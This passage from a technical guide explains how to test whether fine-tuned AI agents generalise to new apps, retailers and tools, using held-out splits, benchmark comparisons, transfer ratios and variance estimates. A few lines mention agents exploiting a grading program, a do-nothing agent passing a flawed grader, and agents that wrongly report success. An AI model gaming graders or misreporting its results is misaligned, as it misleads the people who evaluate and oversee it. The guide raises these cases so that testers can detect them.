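The claim should be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The agent generalises well" is too vague. If the shop plans to buy a garden centre that uses different order software, a more specific claim would be that the agent will complete at least 70% of exchanges and returns there. This claim determines much of the test's design, because the software and the customers must be new to the agent, while the types of task can be familiar.

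The next step is to list what may differ between training and use. For the shop's agent, this includes the type of task, the users, the tools, the interface (the names, formats and error messages through which the agent uses the tools), the grader and the horizon. A new environment, such as the garden centre, changes most of these at once. The shop then labels its material by each of these factors and holds out whole groups for testing. A group is everything that shares a label, such as all conversations with one customer or all tasks that need one tool. The table lists possible splits, roughly from near to far.

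| Held out of training | What stays familiar | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of conversations | Everything else | The agent can do more of the same work |
| All conversations with 200 randomly chosen customers | Tasks, tools and rules | It can serve new customers of the same kind |
| All customers who dictate their messages | Tasks, tools and rules | It can serve this new kind of customer |
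| All conversations longer than 15 steps | Tasks, tools and rules | It can work for longer than it did in training |
| All tasks in which an exchange follows a change of address | Each of the two jobs on its own | It can combine familiar tools in a new way |
| All warranty claims | Customers and most tools | It can do a type of task it has not practised |
| A second version of the order software, with other names and error messages | What the tools do | It can cope with a software update |
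| The garden centre | Retail work in general | It can work for this other retailer |
| An airline's booking desk | Little except the form of the conversation | Its skills extend beyond retail |

The shop can also change the grader in any row, for example by asking customers to judge a sample of the conversations. If the agent has learned to exploit the grading program, its advantage over the base model should shrink when people do the grading.

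Six things that can each be familiar or new give 2^6 = 64 possible combinations. The shop can manage with eight tests: one with everything familiar, six that each change one thing, and one in a new environment. The six single changes help locate a weakness, and the new environment is closest to what the agent will face after the purchase.

One held-out group per test is rarely enough to support a general claim. If the agent does well at the garden centre, the shop has learned how it performs there but not how it performs at retailers in general. To support the broader claim, the number of retailers matters more than the number of conversations, for the same reason that a thousand conversations with ten customers provide little evidence.

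Holding out groups also leaves less data for training. To reduce this problem, the shop can train several agents, leaving out a different group each time, and average their scores on the groups they weren't trained on. It can then train the agent it will deploy on all the data. The average indicates how well the training method handles unfamiliar groups, but the deployed agent itself will not have been tested on any.

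### New websites

*Mind2Web* (2023), a collection of tasks on real websites, is an early example of a graded split. Researchers still use its three test settings, for instance in *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026). The training set has 1,009 tasks from 73 websites. The table shows the three test settings and the results of the original study's best fine-tuned model, which was based on Flan-T5 XL.

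| Test | What is new | Tasks | Steps correct | Whole tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | The task | 252 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Cross-website | The website, in a familiar domain such as travel or shopping | 177 | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| Cross-domain | The whole domain (information or services) | 912 | 39.6% | 2.9% |

In *Mind2Web*, the share of correct steps fell by 13 points on new websites, but no further on new domains. *Mind2Web* concludes that the difficulty comes mainly from differences in the websites' design, not their subject. Any ranking of test material by its distance from the training material is therefore a guess until someone measures it. The shop's agent might do better on an airline's website that uses familiar software than on a garden centre's website that does not.

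Some of the tests could also be harder than others for any agent. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports some evidence against this: an agent that had not trained on Mind2Web scored about the same on all three tests. However, in the original study, GPT-4 scored 36.2% on new tasks and 26.4% on new domains. It had only three examples in its prompt, and each sample contained 50 tasks.

The cross-task test was the closest to the training material, and it was even closer than it looked. In *AdaptAgent*, Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024) compared the wording of its tasks with that of the training tasks using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of different words two tasks share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. One training task asked for the cheapest flight from London to New York on 9 May, and a test task asked for the cheapest flight from New York to Toronto on 29 April.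 They share 8 of 16 words, a similarity of 0.5, and an agent can solve both with nearly the same clicks.

Verma and colleagues therefore pooled the two sets and, for each website, moved the tasks least similar to any other into the test. This removes near-duplicates, but it also fills the test with unusual tasks, which may be harder for other reasons. Word overlap also misses duplicates that are worded differently, such as "Return my lamp" and "send back the desk light". The shop would do better to compare both the wording of each task and the tool calls that solve it.

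### New apps

AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, separates tasks more carefully. It has nine apps with 457 functions, which the agent calls by writing Python code. Its 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios, each with three variants for different simulated users, and all three variants stay in the same set. The ordinary test set has 168 tasks, and a second test set has 417. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), the second set requires functions from the Amazon and Gmail apps, which the training, development and ordinary test sets do not use.

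In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by RL on 72 tasks from only 24 of the scenarios. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on the 90 available training tasks. Their method reruns the grader's checks after every turn and rewards the turns that make progress. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed before and after training.

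| Study | Model | Ordinary test | Unseen apps | Gain on unseen apps as a share of the ordinary gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 39.2 → 71.3 | 21.0 → 45.7 | 77% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 17.8 → 71.5 | 10.7 → 53.0 | 79% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 19.5 → 78.2 | 12.6 → 63.9 | 87% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B | 37.3 → 78.7 | 27.8 → 68.1 | 97% |

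Most of the gain carried over to tasks with unseen apps. Xi and colleagues found much weaker transfer between whole environments, and the difference between the splits probably explains part of the gap. In AppWorld, a new app has its documentation in the usual place and works through the same Python interface, and the same kind of program grades the result. During training, Chen and colleagues' agent learned to look up a function's documentation about 60% more often and to stop guessing passwords. Both habits help with any app in AppWorld, but they would help less in an environment with no documentation.

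In the newer study, larger models carried over a larger share of their gain. This pattern does not depend on the special reward, because the share also rose with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final outcome: it was 74%, 90% and 103%, from the smallest model to the largest. But several methods brought the largest model to only about 78% on the ordinary test. If that test has a ceiling near this level, the ceiling would limit the ordinary gain and make the share look larger.

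Supervised fine-tuning generalised less well. It raised the largest model's score by 12.5 points on the ordinary test and by 3.8 points on unseen apps.

The tasks in the second test set use new apps but also need more complex sequences of actions, so the set does not isolate the effect of new apps. The lower scores before training reflect this added complexity. To separate the two effects, a tester would need simple tasks with unseen apps and complex tasks with familiar ones.

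Scores on AppWorld are comparable only if the agents trained on the same tasks. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) used the development tasks for training too, which gave its agents 147 training tasks instead of 90.

### Changing only the app

Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, kept the task the same and changed only the app. Their benchmark for agents that operate Android phones has 100 tasks, such as setting an alarm for six o'clock. Each task runs in the app that an older benchmark, AndroidWorld, uses for it and in several others. The researchers kept a pair of task and app only if it met four conditions:

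- The app supports the same goal.
- A program can check the same condition for success.
- The task runs from start to finish in the common test software.
- A person can complete it with the six basic actions available to the agent, such as tapping and typing.

This left 520 pairs with 52 apps. Eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. The new apps may be harder to use, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. The check with a person shows only that the tasks are possible.

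Success also varied between new apps, and the standard deviation was typically 20 to 37 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over nine randomly chosen apps would still have a standard error of 10 points. If Tran and colleagues had added only one new app, its result could have been far from the average for new apps.

Other studies separate training and test material by user data or by platform. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, divided the 800 public tasks of Gaia2, a benchmark for personal assistants, by "universe". Each universe contains one set of e-mails, contacts, calendars and files, so the agent cannot have read a test user's messages during training. The apps stay the same. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) went further and trained an agent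 mainly on iPhone apps, then tested it on 116 Android tasks.

### Which tool sequences does a test cover?

A test can contain hundreds of tasks and still cover few ways of using the tools. Suppose the shop's test has 300 tasks that differ in wording and product, but all require the agent to find the customer, open the order and exchange the item. The test covers only two ordered pairs of tools, find–open and open–exchange. Twelve tools allow 144 such pairs and 1,728 triples, although many of them make no sense.

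Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, measure a benchmark's coverage using the sequence of tool names in each task's reference solution, ignoring the arguments and the wording. They count the different pairs, triples and longer runs of tools, and calculate how many changes it takes to turn one sequence into another.

By this measure, the customer service test τ²-Bench is narrow. The reference solutions to its 50 airline tasks contain 30 different tool sequences and only 20 different tool pairs. The published figures imply about 14 tools, so roughly 196 pairs are possible.

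Benchmark authors usually write a story first and then work out which tools it needs. TASTE, the method of Keren and colleagues, starts with the tools. It samples sequences one tool at a time, choosing each tool according to the two before it. A language model judges whether a realistic request could lead to the finished sequence. The program keeps one table of counts for plausible sequences and another for implausible ones. Leaving aside an exponent that changes during the process, the probability of the next tool t is

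P(t | last two tools) ∝ S⁺(t | last two tools) / S⁻(t | last two tools)

Here S⁺ is the share of plausible cases in which t came next, and S⁻ is the corresponding share of implausible cases. The method adds 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero.

For example, suppose the last two tools used in the shop opened an order and then cancelled it, and each table holds 40 such cases. An exchange came next in none of the plausible cases and 25 of the implausible ones, so its weight is 0.1 / 25.1, or 0.004. A transfer to a human came next in 10 plausible cases and 2 implausible ones, so its weight is 10.1 / 2.1, or 4.8. A tool that never came next in either table has a weight of 0.1 / 0.1, or 1. The method therefore avoids combinations already found implausible but still tries new ones.

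After 3,000 attempts, the language model rated 86.7% of the sampled airline sequences plausible, compared with 6.7% of sequences whose tools were chosen at random. The method then draws 2,000 different sequences, groups similar ones and keeps the most central sequence of each group. A language model writes a customer request and database records to fit each sequence.

Another agent checks that a task is solvable by attempting it with the correct tool calls as hints, in shuffled order and with some details missing. Finally, a language model makes the task harder by making the customer vaguer and less cooperative and by adding misleading records to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.

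Keren and colleagues used TASTE to build an extension of τ²-Bench with as many tasks as the original. Generating it cost $725. The table shows success rates on the extension and on a corrected version of the original.

| Agent | Simulated customer | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | 82% → 56% | 87% → 55% | 94% → 61% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
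| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini-3-Flash | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |

According to the paper's summary, Gemini-3-Flash's score fell from 82–94% to 28–61%. The 28% is for success in all three of three attempts, a stricter measure on which the agent scored 68% in the original.

The agents' ranking also changed. When Gemini-3-Flash played the customer, the Gemini-3-Flash agent scored higher than the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent on the original retail and telecom tasks but lower on the new ones.

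Keren and colleagues take the falls as a sign that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. But broader coverage may have contributed little to the falls. Two agents' success in the airline and retail domains was 36% to 55% lower after the final step, which makes the tasks harder, than before it. From the original benchmark to the extension, Gemini-3-Flash's success fell by 53% in airline and 50% in retail when it also played the customer. The harder customers and misleading records could account for nearly all of this fall. The researchers also chose the model that makes tasks harder because it lowered scores more than the alternative did.

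The new tasks are also longer. In the airline domain, the average reference solution grew from 2.8 tool calls to 11.4. Longer sequences contain more pairs and triples and need more changes to turn one into another, so part of the increase in coverage comes from length alone. The average distance between two airline sequences rose from 3.8 to 8.4, but per tool call it fell from 1.3 to 0.7. The rise in the number of different pairs, from 20 to 133, is stronger evidence of broader coverage. That is about two thirds of the possible pairs, a range that would be hard to reach by writing stories.

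Asking a language model for varied sequences seems to work less well than TASTE. Of 100 airline sequences written by GPT-6 Luna, 56 were different, compared with 68 of 100 from TASTE. GPT-6 Luna used the individual tools more evenly but repeated the same combinations more often.

A test with broad coverage may still consist of sequences that the fine-tuned agent practised in training. The shop should therefore also calculate what share of the test's triples never occur in the training data, and report success separately for tasks with and without these unseen triples. It can create this split by picking certain triples and removing every training conversation that contains one.

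Reference solutions show only some of the call sequences that agents use. Chen and colleagues ran their trained agent 100 times on the same task. It succeeded 98 times, and 94 of those runs used a sequence of calls found in no other successful run. A triple that is missing from every reference solution may therefore be common in the agent's training runs, so after RL the shop should count the sequences in those runs. Comparing only tool names also misses differences in arguments and messages, so an exchange of one lamp looks identical to an exchange of six items with two payment methods.

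### Restricting the actions and the horizon

Nobody can list all the histories in an open environment, but a tester might restrict the environment until a full list is possible. Suppose the shop builds a small version with three tools, five permitted sets of arguments for each tool, two possible results for each call and a limit of four steps. With no free text, there are (3 × 5 × 2)^4 = 810,000 possible four-step histories for each opening request. A program can list them all and check which ones occur in the training data.

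This lets the shop place the agent in any history it likes, including ones the agent would seldom reach by itself, such as one in which it has exchanged the lamp too early. If the agent does well in all the familiar histories and badly in the unfamiliar ones, the shop has few explanations to rule out other than the unfamiliarity.

Controlling the test material makes the test less realistic, sometimes much less. *Mind2Web* uses stored copies of web pages and scores each step separately, giving the agent the recorded correct actions as its history, so it leaves out policy-induced shift. It also counts any unrecorded action as a failure, even if the action would have worked. *ScribeAgent* reports that its agent lost points for choosing elements that did the same thing as the recorded ones. If AppWorld had accepted only one recorded path per task, nearly all of the 98 successful runs by Chen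 and colleagues' agent would have failed.

A short list of actions does not by itself make the histories predictable. The phone agents in Tran and colleagues' benchmark have six basic actions, but they can tap anywhere on the screen and type any text. Conversely, agents in AppWorld can write arbitrary code, but their environment is still simplified. Chen and colleagues point out that it has no temporary failures, impossible tasks, scams or people who answer questions.

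The shop should therefore use the small version to find out which changes its agent can't handle, and the open version to estimate how often the agent will fail at the garden centre. The small version can't give that estimate because it doesn't show how often the agent would reach each history when acting freely. The open version should grade the final result, so that it accepts solutions its designers did not think of.

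### Keeping test scores out of development

A careful split loses its value if developers use the test scores to improve the agent. Suppose the shop saves 20 versions of its agent during training, and each would succeed in exactly half of all tasks at the garden centre. On a test with 100 tasks, each version's score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average. A shop that deploys this version and reports its score would overstate the agent's success rate by about nine points, purely through luck. If all versions take the same 100 tasks, their errors will be less independent and the effect will be smaller, but it will not disappear.

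The same thing happens more slowly when developers look at a test score, change the reward and try again. The test tasks then influence how the agent is trained, even though it never trains on them.

Mehta and colleagues trained an agent on office work and tested it on five outside benchmarks. They let no score from these benchmarks influence the reward, the training settings, the choice of version or the decision to stop, although Toolathlon results had already influenced their choice of base model and teacher.

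Developers still need a score to guide their choices, so they need a third set of material. Chen and colleagues chose the best version of their agent on AppWorld's development tasks and only then ran the two tests. Xu and colleagues also use the development score during training. They train eight copies of a model in parallel, and when a copy falls well behind on the development tasks, they replace its weights with those of a better one. The development score then overstates the agent's ability, so they report results on separate test tasks.

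Choosing a training run by its score on separate development material can raise the test score. In eight ordinary RL runs on logic puzzles, the run with the best development score reached 78.0% on the test, compared with an average of 75.4% across all eight.

A development set that contains only familiar material will favour the version that does best on that material, which may not be the version that does best elsewhere. The shop could hold out two groups of retailers, one for choosing between versions and the other for the final test. This requires more held-out retailers, but with only one group the shop would have to either choose without evidence about unfamiliar conditions or use the final test to choose, after which the test would no longer be independent.

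Testers can also bias the result by choosing test material after seeing which agents fail on it. Tran and colleagues fixed all 52 apps before evaluating any agent. Organisers of public competitions can limit how often entrants learn their scores. For the CAR-bench benchmark's competition, organisers scheduled only two evaluation rounds on the hidden test set for July 2026 and based the final ranking on the second.

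## How can a fall in score be traced to unfamiliarity?

Testers can trace a fall in score to unfamiliarity mainly by comparing the fine-tuned agent, on the same unfamiliar tasks, with its base model and with an agent trained on tasks of that kind. The base model's score indicates how hard the tasks were before fine-tuning, and the score of the agent trained on such tasks indicates how much training could have improved on the base model's score. Testers must also check the grader and the software, because a fault in either can cause a completed task to be marked as failed.

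### Comparing gains instead of scores

Suppose the household shop tests its agent on its own exchanges and on the garden centre's.

| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Fine-tuned agent | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Gain from fine-tuning | 40 points | 5 points | 35 points |

The fine-tuned agent scores 45 points lower at the garden centre. It already scored 10 points lower there before training, probably because the tasks are harder. Training also raised its score by 35 points less there, which accounts for the rest of the gap.

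Unfamiliarity may not explain all 35, because the garden centre's tasks could also be harder to learn. To find out, the shop can train another agent on garden-centre tasks, using the same base model, method and amount of data, and test it on garden-centre tasks it hasn't seen. If that agent reaches 70%, training can add 40 points there, just as it did in the household shop. The original agent gained 5 of those 40 points, so its transfer ratio is

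(35 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 12.5%

If the agent trained at the garden centre reached only 40%, the ratio would be 50%. Most of the 35 points would then come from tasks that this kind of training hardly improves. (*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "transfer ratio" for something else, an agent's final performance with transfer divided by its final performance without it.)

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used a similar comparison to separate the effect of imperfect labels from the effect of a new dataset. They trained reward models, which predict which of two answers is better, on one dataset labelled by a weaker model, then tested them on other datasets. With the simplest training method, these models scored on average 6.37 points lower than models trained on correct labels from the target dataset. Models trained on correct labels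 from the original dataset still scored 5.22 points lower than those trained on the target dataset. The weaker model's labels therefore accounted for only 1.15 points of the gap, and the change of dataset for the rest.

### When the transfer ratio misleads

The ratio becomes meaningless when training on the target adds almost nothing. In one comparison by Le and colleagues, the weaker model scored 71.05% and a stronger model trained on correct labels scored 71.31%. Another model scored 1.72 points above the weaker one, so a ratio of the same form divides 1.72 by 0.26 and gives 661.5%. That model also outscored the one trained on correct labels, which shows that a model trained on the target is a reference point, not an upper limit. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reported accuracy in its main text because differences in this ratio were not informative.

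Even with a reasonable denominator, the ratio can be very uncertain. If the base model and the fine-tuned agent each attempt 500 garden-centre tasks and their results are independent, the 5-point gain has a standard error of about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.8 to 10.8 points, so the interval for the ratio runs from −2% to 27%, even if the 40-point denominator is exact.

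A base model that scores near zero may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but write its actions in a format that the test software cannot read. In an example from *Bel* (2026) with agents that operate screens, the software could not read an action in 17% to 43% of the answers by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, depending on the test set, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the prompt or used the wrong quotation marks. For GUI-R1-3B, a fine-tuned agent, this happened in one of 9,431 answers. Part of such an agent's apparent gain therefore comes only from correct formatting. The tester can count unreadable answers separately, or show the base model a few correctly formatted actions before the test.

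Scores near 100% cause the opposite problem. If the base model scores 90%, the agent trained on the target scores 98% and the shop's agent scores 97%, the ratio is 87.5%. But the test has too few hard tasks to distinguish the two trained agents, and the ratio might be much lower on harder exchanges. The shop should therefore publish all the scores with the ratio.

### Broken tasks and faulty graders

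A test that depends on websites can stop working when they change. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate computers. This lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 percentage points. A tester who had trained an agent on other programs could easily have mistaken this drop for poor generalisation.

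The control is to have a program or a person complete every task in the current version of the test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends suspecting the task or the grader first when an agent makes many attempts at a task and fails them all.

An agent can pass some tests without doing anything. In the version of τ-bench that Zhu and colleagues examined, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were intentionally impossible, and on those tasks the grader accepted any run that left the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. If the shop trained its agent on the retail tasks and the agent then could not use the airline tools at all, it would still score 38% on the airline tasks. Running a do-nothing agent in both environments would show what score an agent can get in each without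 acting.

Suppose the grader rejects a share m of real successes and accepts a share f of real failures. An agent with a true success rate s then receives a score of

f + (1 − m − f) × s

With s = 60%, m = 5% and f = 5%, the score is 59%. If the garden centre's grader is stricter and m is 25%, the score falls to 47% even though the agent's ability is the same. The stricter grader also shrinks a true gain of 40 points to 28. The transfer ratio stays the same, because the factor (1 − m − f) is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. It cancels only if the grader makes the same errors with every agent, which was not the case for the unreadable answers in *Bel*.

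Running the grader twice does not reveal these errors because, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out, a deterministic grader gives the same result each time, whether or not that result is correct. The shop needs people to grade a sample of passes and failures from each environment and each agent.

### Prompts, software and missing information

The software that gives the model its prompt and carries out its actions, often called the scaffold, can also change the score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified. Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. DeepSWE, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, solved 34.4% with the scaffold from its training and 31.4% with a new one.

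The sampling temperature mattered even more for DeepSWE. It scored 10.5 points higher than Qwen3-32B with its training scaffold and each model's recommended temperature, but 3.1 points lower at a temperature of 0. A tester who changed the temperature along with the environment could have attributed this reversal to the environment.

Small changes to the prompt can also affect scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed a single instruction so that it encouraged an agent to stop and report when it had difficulties. A program then prompted the agent to continue. The agent's average score on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

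A tester can check whether missing knowledge causes a failure by supplying the knowledge and repeating the test. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, let GPT-4.1 explore websites before it received any tasks and write down how they responded to its actions. With these notes in the prompt, its success on 48 tasks that span several websites rose from 2% to 23%. Much of its difficulty therefore came from not knowing how the websites worked. However, notes might also help on familiar websites, so the shop should provide them for both its own software and the garden centre's and compare the improvements.

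### Separating external from policy-induced shift

In a free run, the agent carries out the whole task and faces both external and policy-induced shift. Fixed-history replay leaves only the external shift. The tester gives the agent a recorded history from a competent employee, notes the next action it chooses, and moves to the next recorded history whatever that action was.

A replay score is a share of correct decisions and a free-run score is a share of completed tasks, so the tester can't simply subtract one from the other. To make them comparable, an expert can judge individual actions at random points in both kinds of run. The results might look like this:

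| Actions the expert approves | Employees' histories | Agent's own histories |
|---|---|---|
| Household shop | 98% | 96% |
| Garden centre | 93% | 80% |

The new software alone lowers the score by 5 points, and the agent's own histories alone lower it by 2. Together they lower it by 18, so most of the fall occurs when the agent has to deal with the consequences of its own actions in unfamiliar software.

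The agent's own histories may also be harder for anyone to continue from, for example after it has exchanged the lamp without the chair. The shop can check this by letting an expert take over from the agent at various points. Lauffer and colleagues used such takeovers to produce training data for software repair. Their student solved 36% of the training problems by itself, and 62.3% of runs succeeded when the expert took over partway, so many of the student's histories were recoverable. Measuring how much damage the student had done would also require the expert's success rate on the same problems when it works from the start.

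### What replay and free runs miss

Most replay tests, like *Mind2Web*, credit only the recorded action and give the agent no chance to recover from a mistake. *GUI-Libra* (2026) proves a bound that shows why this can make replay scores poor predictors of success in free runs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent that completed 12% of tasks in replay and 36% on live websites. *UItron* (2025), which presents an agent that operates phone apps, also reports higher success in live tests and attributes this to recovery from errors.

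Replay can still be useful for comparing agents on short tasks. *OpenCUA* (2025) found a clear positive correlation between the share of steps agents got right in replay and their success in live tasks limited to 15 steps. But good agents tend to do well on both measures, so the correlation does not show that replay can detect how an agent copes with its own mistakes.

A change can improve single decisions without improving whole tasks. In *TRACER*, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) built a program that shortlists likely tools for an agent at each step. In replay, the shortlist raised GPT-5.4's accuracy in choosing the next tool from 57.2% to 61.9%. In free runs, task success was 58.3% with the shortlist and 58.2% without it. The comparison is not exact, because the shortlist contained 5 of the 128 tools in replay and about 30 in the free runs.

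The recordings can mislead testers. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an ALFWorld run in which the model tried to go to a bin it had already reached. The software replaced this invalid command with a valid one and stored the replacement as the agent's action. Testers should therefore keep the model's original text as well. They should also count actions that the test software doesn't support. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) leaves out steps with such actions to avoid penalising models unfairly, but in a test of an unfamiliar interface these actions may be the failures the tester is looking for.

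Recorded histories are also weak evidence of what would happen after a different choice. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted software repair runs 30% of the way through and let a different model continue. The new model matched only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps before it first diverged. When the original model continued from the same point, the figure was 27% for one model and 74% for the other, even at a temperature of 0. A tester who compares two agents this way therefore also needs to restart each run with the original model, to measure how much of the difference is random. The models in this small pilot solved at most 3% of the issues, so the results provide little evidence about how such differences affect success.

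Free runs avoid these problems but do not show where the agent went wrong. Each agent's earlier actions also affect the situations it faces later, so a difference between two agents at step 20 may come from those situations rather than from how well the agents decide.

### Finding the stage at which runs fail

Success rates for each stage give a first indication of where free runs fail. Suppose the shop divides each exchange into four stages and counts how many of 100 runs complete each stage.

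| Stage | Household shop | Garden centre |
|---|---|---|
| Find the customer | 98 | 95 |
| Open the right order | 96 | 90 |
| Exchange the item | 84 | 40 |
| Finish correctly | 80 | 35 |

Of the runs that opened the right order, 88% completed the exchange at the household shop but 44% at the garden centre. Success rates at the other stages differ much less, so the shop should examine the exchange tool first. Runs that reach a late stage may be the easier ones, which can inflate the success rates at late stages.

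Recording how runs end also helps. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, distinguishes agents that wrongly report success, agents that complete the task but keep going until the step limit, and agents that do neither. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify their agents' failures. Before the additional training, 58% of the student's failed runs that produced no code change had become stuck in a loop. GPT-5 read only the last 20 turns of each run, so it may have missed the earlier mistake that led to the failure.

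### Changing tools, users and horizon together

Tests that change one thing at a time can miss problems that appear only when several things change together. A factorial design tests every combination. Familiar or new tools, familiar or new users, and short or long tasks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. The shop would run both the fine-tuned agent and the base model in all eight.

Testing every combination of the three changes uses runs efficiently. If the agent makes 800 runs, 100 in each condition, the average effect of new tools can be estimated by comparing the 400 runs with new tools to the 400 without. Splitting the same 800 runs between one familiar condition and three single changes would compare only 200 with 200, and would not show the effects of combining changes.

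Two changes interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the test by Shen and colleagues, long conversations and unrepeated rules interacted for GPT-5.5. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) found an interaction in training data between who produced the history, the student or the teacher, and which of them wrote the beginning of each action. Student histories generally helped when the teacher wrote the beginnings but consistently hurt when the student wrote them.

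Arithmetic alone should produce some interaction in long tasks. Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right with familiar tools and 98% with new ones, and any error ruins the task.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| New tools | 81.7% | 36.4% |

New tools lower the agent's score by 8.7 points on short tasks and 24.1 on long ones, although the agent is no worse at late steps than at early ones. To find out whether long histories make the new tools harder to use, the shop should convert the scores to success rates per step. If the agent completed only 20% of the long tasks with new tools, its success rate would be 96.8% per step instead of 98%, and the extra steps alone would not explain the larger fall.

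### Repeating the test and repeating the training

An agent's score varies between runs even when the set-up stays the same. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their set-ups ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove it. Runs on the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text.

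If single-run scores have a standard deviation σ, the number of runs per agent needed to detect a true difference δ is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. Comparing two gains takes twice as many, because four scores vary instead of two. To detect a 2-point difference between the gains on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the shop would need 18 runs in each of the four conditions. These numbers cover only variation between attempts at the same tasks. The choice of tasks and correlation between conversations with the same user add further uncertainty.

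More test runs also say nothing about how the agent would have turned out if the shop had trained it again. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recalls earlier findings that the initial settings, the sampling of training data and the choice of hyperparameters can all change the outcome of a comparison. If training runs have a standard deviation σ_train and test runs σ_test, the variance of the average over R trained agents with n tests each is

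σ_train² / R + σ_test² / (R × n)

Suppose σ_train is 4 points and σ_test is 1.5. Testing one agent 100 times gives a standard error of 4.0 points, while training five agents and testing each three times gives 1.8. The shop needs the second approach if it wants to know whether its training method generalises. If it only wants to know how well its current agent will perform, it can put all its effort into testing that agent.

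Some researchers repeat their training. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), a study of web agents, averages every success rate over three training runs. Three runs are better than one, but the average is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction.

### Average success and reliability

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose each attempts every task ten times and succeeds in 80% of all attempts. The first agent succeeds eight times on every task, while the second always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The measure pass^k estimates the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. For a task with c successes in m attempts, it is

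C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For five attempts, the first agent's pass^5 is 56 / 252, or 22%, and the second agent's is 80%. A related measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and for five attempts it is 100% for the first agent and 80% for the second.

In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of issues on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If unfamiliar tools lower pass^5 but hardly change pass@5, the agent can still use them, but less consistently. If pass@5 also falls, there are more tasks that the agent rarely or never completes.

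This inconsistency shows up in the results for individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A tester who ran each task only once could easily mistake such a drop for the effect of an unfamiliar environment.

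## Can a test stay out of distribution as training broadens?

A test can stay out of distribution as training broadens, but only if it changes something that all the training environments share. For example, if a developer trains an agent on hundreds of shops, one more shop is hardly a test of unfamiliar conditions, but it may still be one if the agent has to call the shop's tools in a different way than in training.

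Training has broadened quickly because developers now use language models to write training environments. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts the current scale of RL for agents at about a million environments.

At that scale, the training environments can include one that closely resembles the test, even if nobody copied it. Suppose one generated environment in a million closely resembles the garden centre's order software. If the environments are independent, the chance that at least one of N resembles it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N. This chance is 0.05% for 526 environments and 63% for a million.

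### Generating a thousand environments

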